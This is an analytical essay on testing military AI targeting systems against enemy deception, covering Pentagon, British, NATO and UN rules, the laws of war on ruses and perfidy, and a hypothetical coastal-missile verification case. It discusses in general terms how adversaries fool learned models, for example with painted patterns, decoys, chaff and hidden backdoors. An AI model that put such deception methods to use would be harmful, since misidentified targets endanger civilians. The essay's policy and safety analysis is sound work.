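An enemy could try to make an American drone hit an ally's convoy, and testers are more likely to overlook this danger than the danger of hidden trucks. The enemy needs to succeed only once, so average performance is a poor measure of the risk, and a test that counts only missed enemy vehicles doesn't measure it at all.

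The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet tell whether a new version will keep the phrase "realistic and practicable".

Congress may put some of the rules into law, which would make them harder for the Pentagon to relax. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported on one set of provisions in the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and give Congress details of its AI safety tests. Senators Coons and Reed introduced a separate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, on how the Pentagon reviews and verifies such weapons. Incident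 reports could be especially valuable as evidence about enemy-made inputs, because a test range cannot supply real deceptions.

### The test office

American law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests and reports to Congress and the defence secretary. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, which applies its rules for operational and live-fire testing to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2025 guidebooks cover the earlier, developmental tests and are advisory. The one on autonomous systems lists individual weather factors but does not specify what the enemy might do.

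In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half of the 94 people it had employed. He also ended its contractor support. The memorandum described some of the office's work as redundant and put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

The military services run the trials themselves, so the cut did not end testing. But under the directive, this office is the main body outside the services that judges whether a trial included enough enemy action. It takes specialists to plan a trial with jamming, decoys and altered vehicles, and to notice when a service has left these out. A smaller office will probably have to accept more of what the services propose.

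The 2026 memorandum gives other agencies a part in setting test methods. The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. These agencies' extensive knowledge of attacks on computers and signals should help. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director are to review the methods before any publication.

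### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

Under JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI, how much a team must show about enemy action depends on how it defines the system's operating domain. If the domain for a truck recogniser is "military vehicles in open country", an assessor can fairly ask about painted stripes, camouflage nets and dummy vehicles. If it is "military vehicles in standard paint", the same test record may be enough, but the commander has to know that the approval no longer applies if the enemy repaints its vehicles. Each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer for responsible AI, who could insist on the wider domain.

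In 2021, NATO's members agreed on an AI strategy that contains six principles for responsible AI. Under the principle of reliability, each use must be explicit and well defined, and testing covers safety, security and robustness within that use. This limit has the same weakness as an operating domain. The strategy does warn that opponents will try to exploit flaws in allied AI and manipulate it. In 2023, a NATO review board began developing a certification standard for companies and governments to check their projects against the principles. NATO does not appear to have published a standard under which a weapon would fail if it were too easy to deceive.

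China has published positions on military AI but apparently no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it called weapons unacceptable if they kill indiscriminately and nobody can stop them once they have started, and acceptable if they stay under human control. A weapon could stay under human control and still be easy to fool. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022, and Russia maintains that existing international law is sufficient. Neither country has said publicly how much deception its weapons must withstand. Both may have secret rules, and Russia has more recent experience of deceiving drones than almost any other country.

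### What a legal review must foresee

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, separately requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules, and Directive 3000.09 extends the review to modifications. Only a minority of the treaty's members are known to have a standing procedure for these reviews, and no member has to publish its results.

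The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, limited a state's duty in its 1987 commentary to judging the weapon in its normal or expected use. The state need not foresee every possible misuse, because almost any weapon can be misused. The commentary predates learned models, and lawyers can apply it to deception in two ways.

On a narrow reading, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if its users cannot direct it at a military target or limit its effects. A rifle does not become indiscriminate because a soldier may shoot at a dummy, and neither does a drone because stripes can fool it. Deception matters later, when a commander plans a particular attack and must do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States broadly takes this approach to autonomous weapons.

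A wider reading treats enemy deception as part of a weapon's normal use, since every army practises deception. On that reading, reviewers have to ask what the weapon does when an enemy tries to fool it, at least by methods the reviewers can reasonably foresee. The ICRC went further in 2021 and called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a ban might force a state to abandon a weapon because it could not predict how the weapon would respond to an enemy.

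The wider reading is more convincing for methods that are already known. After May 2026, a reviewer can hardly call striped trucks unforeseeable. But it would be unreasonable to expect reviewers to foresee a backdoor that a contractor has hidden with a secret key. They can still record which deceptions the testers tried, and limit the weapon to places where an untested deception would do little harm to civilians.

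### Ruses and perfidy

Most of the tricks that Russia and Ukraine have used are lawful. Article 37 of the Protocol permits ruses of war, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or make it act recklessly without breaking any rule of war. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Striped trucks, tyres on bombers and Parodiya drones are clearly ruses of this kind. A state therefore cannot excuse a weapon's error by claiming that the enemy broke the law by using them.

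Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, or obliges the enemy to protect someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. The Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A soldier who pretends to be a civilian to get close and shoot commits perfidy. The rule is meant to protect real civilians, because an army that has been attacked by soldiers posing as civilians will hesitate to spare the next civilians it meets.

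The reported use of civilian-looking trucks to carry Russian supplies is harder to classify. The driver feigns civilian status but may only want to arrive alive, and the prohibition on perfidy covers killing, injuring and capturing. Some lawyers would therefore not call it perfidy unless soldiers attack from the truck. Others would still object that the disguise breaks soldiers' duty to distinguish themselves from civilians.

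The drafters did not consider deception aimed at software. Suppose an enemy covers a missile launcher with a pattern that a person sees as odd camouflage and a drone's model labels "ambulance". A painted red cross would be unlawful in itself, as a misuse of the emblem. The pattern contains no emblem, but it arguably betrays the confidence of the people who built the model to spare ambulances and relied on it to do so. The opposing argument, that the pattern is an ordinary ruse because a model has no confidence to betray, is weaker. If enemies exploit this protection often enough, armies will remove it from their software, and real ambulances will lose it.

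The reverse trick, in which a pattern on a bus causes a drone to misidentify it as a military truck, is not perfidy, because it invites the belief that the bus has no protection. It is still not a lawful ruse, because whoever applies the pattern deliberately endangers civilians by using them to draw fire.

### Who answers for a deceived weapon

If the drone then hits the bus, both sides may be responsible. Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar, proposed in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2024 that the more foreseeable the harm was, the more responsibility should pass to whoever took the countermeasure. Someone who marks a bus to attract a strike can easily foresee the deaths, while someone who paints a truck to hide it usually cannot foresee that the drone will turn to a bus instead.

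Under Article 51 of the Protocol, the side that launched the drone must keep protecting civilians even if its enemy breaks the rules. Its commanders must take feasible precautions, treat a person as a civilian if in doubt, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The last duty has little effect if commanders can learn that the target is protected only from software that the enemy has fooled.

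To convict, a criminal court would normally have to find that someone hit the bus intentionally or, in some legal systems, recklessly. An operator who honestly believed the software would probably be acquitted. Human Rights Watch (2023), which called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons, counts accountability among its main concerns. Armed forces usually reply that the commander who orders the attack remains accountable. But in Tan's example, a commander sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then go looking for single tanks, it is unclear whether the commander would be accountable for what they hit.

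A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty, because the Protocol makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do. Lawyers disagree about honest mistakes. Some say a state breaks the law whenever it directs an attack at civilians, however reasonable the error, while others say it breaks the law only if its forces failed to take the precautions the situation allowed.

On the second view, the test record could decide the case. A government that certified its recogniser on 10,000 ordinary scenes, knew that nobody had tried to make it mark buses, and then used it on a busy road would struggle to call the error reasonable. Its defence would be much stronger if a red team had spent three months trying and the enemy had used an unknown method. The commander might also point to the certificate. If it clearly stated that the tests included no altered vehicles, the commander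 would have been warned to take more care. But much of the blame would shift to the officials who signed it if it merely claimed "sufficient confidence" against an adaptive enemy.

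## What is such a certificate worth to another state?

Unlike commanders and courts, a rival government usually can't ask the officials who signed a certificate what the tests left out, and it would have more reason to doubt their answer.

Suppose State A guards its coast with missiles, and AI software decides which ships to attack. A declares a zone that reaches 20 kilometres out to sea and promises its rival, State B, that the system will not fire on any ship outside it. To support the promise, A runs 20,000 trials in which real and simulated ships pass outside the zone in all kinds of weather. B's officers watch every trial, and the system never fires.

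### What B learns from 20,000 trials

If the trials are random and independent, the 3/n rule gives B 95% confidence that the system would wrongly fire on at most 0.015% of the ships that pass in similar conditions. If 40 ships pass each day, or 14,600 a year, a system at this limit would wrongly attack about two a year. The real rate may be far lower, but A would need about 440,000 trials without a failure to show that it is below one attack in ten years.

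B must also believe that A will use the software it tested. Looking at the hardware can't confirm this, because two coastal batteries with identical radars and launchers can run different programs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with nuclear inspections. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find no comparable measurement for AI.

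A could publish a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could then compare it with the software at the missile site, if they could tell which program the computers were running. But every fix to the software would change the fingerprint, leaving B with test results for a program A no longer uses.

Even if the trials tested the right software, they may have left out whatever causes the first failure. Holland Michel (2021) argued in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that data in war will differ from data in testing, partly because opponents interfere with the data. He told UNIDIR (2021) that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This is a good reason not to treat any list of trials as complete, but B can't infer from it how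 often A's system will fail.

### Methods that B keeps secret

B's navy may have a method that A has never seen for putting a false ship on A's radar. It will not use the method in the trials, since navies save such techniques for war. The 20,000 trials therefore include only deceptions that A knows about or B is willing to reveal.

For this promise, the gap matters less to B than one might expect, because B would normally use its secret methods to hide its ships or to make A waste missiles, and it doesn't want to draw fire onto its own crews. B can also choose not to use those methods near the zone. The remaining danger is that a method meant to blind the radar might also shift the apparent position of a real ship.

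A third state may also have found the method and may want A and B to fight. In June 2021, someone falsified the public tracking data of a British and a Dutch warship so that both appeared to be approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed them still in port in Odesa. If A's software relied on such data, an outsider could make B's ship appear to enter the zone without touching either country's equipment.

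*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies a further problem in negotiations over such systems. The paper is about how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of its more speculative ideas is a weapon that stays locked unless its owner has been attacked. The owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and the rival might hide an attack to keep it locked. Each side therefore has a reason to argue for unlocking conditions that it secretly knows how to fake.

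In the coastal example, B might propose that A's system spare every ship that broadcasts a hospital ship's identity code. A would have to wonder whether B could fake the code. B would also have reason for suspicion, because A could feed its own system a false position for B's ship, sink the ship, and truthfully report that the software had followed its rule.

### Faking a signal or suppressing one

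Patell and Guest also distinguish between faking a signal and suppressing one. An enemy may only need to jam a radio message to suppress it, which may be easier than forging an authenticated one. With physical sensors such as radar, however, it may be easier to create a false alarm than to hide an object completely.

A's system fires when it detects a ship inside the zone, so anyone who wants it to fire wrongly must create a false detection. That may be the easier kind of deception on radar. A could instead keep every missile locked until the launcher receives a digitally signed order from headquarters. An outsider would then have to forge the signature to cause an attack, and jamming would only keep the missiles on the ground.

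B would find the second rule much more reassuring. But B could also jam the order on the morning of an invasion, so A would probably refuse the rule or keep a secret way around it. Patell and Guest do not discuss coastal missiles; this conflict follows from the example. It suggests that A will be most reluctant to make the promises that are hardest for a third party to break, because those promises may leave its coast undefended.

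### What A gives away by showing its tests

By watching 20,000 trials, B's officers also learn how to attack the system. Suppose it ignores anything shorter than five metres, so that it does not fire on buoys. The officers might notice this, and B could then build explosive boats four metres long. A list of the system's past failures would help B even more. B could also pass all of this information to an ally.

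Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge a common criticism of arms control, that openness can expose weaknesses to an adversary. They compare AI with biological weapons, which most states have renounced by treaty. After decades of negotiation, that treaty still has no formal inspection system, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to inspect, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

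A can protect its secrets by showing less. It may switch off the radar modes it is saving for war, so B watches a different system from the one it would face. A may also leave out conditions in which the system did badly. If A ran 50,000 trials in private and then invited B to watch only the kinds of trial in which the system never failed, B would see a mediocre system perform perfectly.

B could demand to draw the trials at random from an agreed list. That would stop A from picking easy cases one by one, although A would still have to agree to the list. The trade is also uneven over time, because B may remember a weakness in the radar for years, while the test results lose value with A's next software update.

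### When B's decoys draw fire

A warship's crew who believe they are under attack may launch decoys, such as floating radar reflectors or clouds of metal strips called chaff. These can cause an automatic weapon to fire towards the ship they were meant to protect. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* launched chaff against an Iraqi missile. An automatic gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, locked onto the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

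The same thing could happen off A's coast. Suppose one of B's frigates is 22 kilometres out, two kilometres outside the zone, when it detects A's targeting radar. It launches chaff, and a wind of 30 kilometres an hour carries the cloud into the zone within four minutes. A's system detects what looks like a large ship inside the zone and fires. The missile may fly through the cloud and lock on to the frigate behind it. In the Falklands War of 1982, British warships used chaff against Argentine missiles, which then hit the supply ship *Atlantic Conveyor* and killed 12 people.

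Neither state can discover this fault alone, because that would take testing A's software against B's newest decoys, and neither state has both. Each side's equipment could still pass its own tests. The argument follows from the example, and the *Missouri* incident makes it plausible, although the *Jarrett*'s gun did not use a modern learned model.

This may still be the easiest of the four difficulties to reduce. Companies sell many decoys abroad, so A could buy some and include them in its trials. B could keep its ships five kilometres farther out, which would restrict their movement somewhat but require no access to A's software. Neither step would help against a decoy B has kept secret, or in a crisis when B's captains feel they have to come closer.

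### After a missile hits a ship

Suppose a missile from A's system hits B's frigate outside the zone. A says that someone deceived its software. This may be true, but A would say the same after an honest fault or a deliberate attack, so the statement alone gives B no reason to change its mind. Patell and Guest use the economists' term "cheap talk" for assurances that a speaker can give without sacrificing anything.

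A good test record can make the accident more dangerous. Suppose B had estimated the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by A at 1%, of an honest fault at 2%, and of deception by a third state at 1%. After the missile hits, these chances are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, so B should think it 25% likely that A attacked deliberately. If A's trials had persuaded B that the yearly chance of an honest fault was only 0.2%, B should instead think a deliberate attack about 45% likely, since 1/(1 + 0.2 + 1) is about 0.45.

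These numbers are invented, and a good record would also make honest faults less common. But whenever a certificate makes B think an honest fault is less likely without changing its view of A's intentions, B will be more inclined to see a failure as an attack. A would therefore do well to tell B how its system might fail, even if this weakens the promise.

States have struggled to agree on such explanations even when no AI was involved. In January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted it and later blamed a misaligned radar and human error. Canada, which had lost many citizens, did not report until June 2021 that it had found no evidence of premeditation, whereas B's government might have an hour to decide whether to retaliate.

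Fujimoto and Benz cite a similar warning from Meserole, who took part in a 2023 discussion of AI in nuclear command. If others interpret an accident with military AI as aggression, calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult. Governments normally settle misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened. If a learned model caused the accident, A might be unable to explain the failure convincingly or guarantee that it will not happen again.

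A could install a sealed recorder that stores everything the sensors receive. If B trusted the seal, the recording might show that a false ship had appeared on the radar, but it might not show who put it there. The recording would also show B what the system detects and when it fires, so A might prefer to keep it secret even when it would prove A innocent.

### Does a certificate show good intentions?

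A state that pays for 20,000 trials does at least show that it is careful and competent. It will probably have fewer accidents than a state that tests its software less thoroughly, even if both overlook the same unknown deception.

The trials are much weaker evidence of A's intentions. In the theory that Patell and Guest draw on, money spent in advance is a "sunk cost", which a state loses whatever it does later. Suppose the trials cost A 5 units and a surprise attack on B's fleet would be worth 50 to A. A hostile A would still gain 45 overall, so it would pay for the trials if they persuaded B to bring its ships closer.

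A penalty that A pays only if it breaks the promise would work better. If A deposited assets worth 60 with a neutral country and forfeited them after any shot outside the zone, the attack would leave it worse off. Patell and Guest doubt that any realistic penalty could restrain a state whose AI let it dominate all others. A would gain much less from a coastal ambush, so a penalty is more likely to outweigh the gain.

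But a penalty also gives others a reason to deceive the system. B, or a third state, could sail an empty hull just outside the zone, trick A's software into firing on it, and make A lose its deposit. Patell and Guest point out a similar danger in their proposal for automatic punishments. The larger the penalty, the more certain a state would want to be that an adversary cannot trigger it.

### If B fears only an unprovoked attack

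B may only want to know that A's software will not attack a patrol boat or ferry on an ordinary day, when nobody is jamming the radar or launching decoys. The trials are useful evidence of that, because conditions should then be similar. Most merchant ships need little assurance beyond this.

The promise is less reliable in a crisis, when B's warships are near the zone with their decoys ready. It would be weaker still if A reserved the right to fire when provoked. The software would then have to determine whether a radar lock or a rocket launch was an attack, which is much harder than determining where a ship is. Patell and Guest make the same comparison, and think states could more easily agree on limits of place because a weapon then only has to determine its own location.

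### A neutral laboratory

A neutral laboratory could test A's software with methods that B does not want A to see. A would give the laboratory a copy of the software, B would give it the methods, and the laboratory would report only whether the software passed.

Even a result of only "pass" or "fail" would reveal something. If the system failed, A would know that B has a method that works and could start looking for it. If it passed, B would learn that its secret methods are useless against that version. B would also have to trust the laboratory not to leak them, so it would probably hand over only methods it could do without. The Pentagon kept its most secret techniques out of SABER, its own red-team programme, so states seem unlikely to give theirs to foreigners.

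Fujimoto and Benz likewise write that international verification would need computers every participating state trusts, which they call an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge. A laboratory could still be useful for testing against deception methods that are no longer secret, such as false tracking data and commercial decoys. B would then know that A's system had been tested against deceptions that A did not choose.

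### Promises that B can check

A could add promises that depend less on what its software detects. Some limits apply regardless of what a system detects, but B still needs a way to confirm that A has imposed them.

| What A promises | How B could check | What B would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The missiles cannot fly beyond the zone | Inspect their size and fuel, and watch test flights | Whether A has longer-range missiles elsewhere |
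| The site holds no more than eight missiles | Count the launchers on satellite pictures and visit the site | Whether A could bring more at short notice |
| A does not aim radar at ships outside the zone | Record the radar signals that reach B's own ships | Whether A also aims with cameras, which emit nothing |
| A person approves every launch | Visit the control room and watch exercises | Whether A would switch to automatic fire in a crisis |
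| Trials follow an agreed procedure | Send observers | How the next software update behaves |

The limit on range is the strongest, because it does not depend on the software. It also weakens A's defence, since an enemy could shell the coast from beyond the missiles' reach. A could instead use longer-range missiles that disable themselves at the edge of the zone. But these would need a position estimate that an enemy cannot falsify, and B would have to believe that every missile contains the disabling device. Patell and Guest add that such limits reassure a rival only if they cover a large enough share of the owner's weapons.

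B can collect evidence about the radar promise without A's help, which is an unusual advantage. Suppose B's ships make 1,000 passages a year and record no targeting radar for three years. By the 3/n rule, A's system probably aims at B's ships on no more than one passage in 1,000 under such conditions. This record comes from the software A actually uses and from B's real ships, and it can reveal a near miss before anyone dies. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1972, agreeing that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other.

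Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each state may do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. They recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of five American missiles was false. Sunlight on clouds had caused the satellites' error. The Patriot crews in 2003, however, trusted their system. Holland Michel warns in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* that soldiers might have no time to check a deceived drone's report before acting on it.

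Fujimoto and Benz also propose research on monitoring the computing power that states use for military AI. They hypothesise that computing power is more closely linked to risk in military systems than in general-purpose ones, but have not tested this. B would probably learn little about A's coastal battery from such monitoring. Software that recognises ships can run on modest computers, and the amount of computing power does not show whether the software will mistake a decoy for a frigate.

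### Hotlines and switching off

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They discuss confidence-building measures as an alternative, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. UNIDIR's *AI International Security* (2023) lists technical failures and misread intentions among the risks these measures should address. A hotline could help with both, and Fujimoto and Benz argue that states should set up such channels before they deploy autonomous weapons.

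In the coastal example, A would give B better evidence of an accident by switching off the system within minutes of the call and lowering its launchers than by apologizing. B's satellites or aircraft may be able to see these steps. A state in the middle of a planned attack would lose its advantage by taking them, while a state that had made a mistake would lose less. B could abuse the arrangement by staging an incident to get the system switched off just before attacking, so A would probably agree only to a short pause.

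### What governments have agreed about testing

The United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It calls for rigorous testing of military AI within well-defined uses and throughout its service life, and for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and it leaves each state to decide how much of its testing to disclose. State A could follow it and still define the use of its coastal system as "peacetime conditions without jamming".

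At the United Nations, a group of governmental experts has spent years working on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), says that states should limit a weapon's types of targets, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it can carry out without human intervention. States should also be able to deactivate it in time. Several of these limits resemble promises that B could check. A limit on target types is weaker because it depends on the weapon recognising its target.

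The December draft says that states should include "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" in testing, but it does not mention enemy deception. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots urged caution about relying on such simulations. Like A's trials, a simulation leaves out any deception its designers do not know about.

A later draft, from July 2026, went further. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for weapons that find, select and attack targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. The word "variable" could cover an enemy who keeps changing its methods, but a state could also read it to mean weather and terrain.

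Some governments objected to the terms in the paragraph on predictability and reliability. In September, the chair acknowledged that these governments did not regard the terms as agreed in the laws of war or as having a shared meaning, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair added explanations but kept the paragraph because many other states considered it very important. The group then adopted its report by consensus, according to another United Nations transcript (2026). A and B could both accept "adequately reliable" and still disagree about whether a system that fires on chaff meets that standard.

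On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons gave the experts two more years to write an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it should be legally binding until afterwards. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others were able to block a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the convention works by consensus. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

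The experts will therefore be drafting in 2027 and 2028, and no binding international standard for testing these weapons is likely before then. They could still add a duty to share information after an incident. The December draft requires only "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war. Under that wording, A would run its own investigation of the attack on B's frigate and would not have to show B the result.
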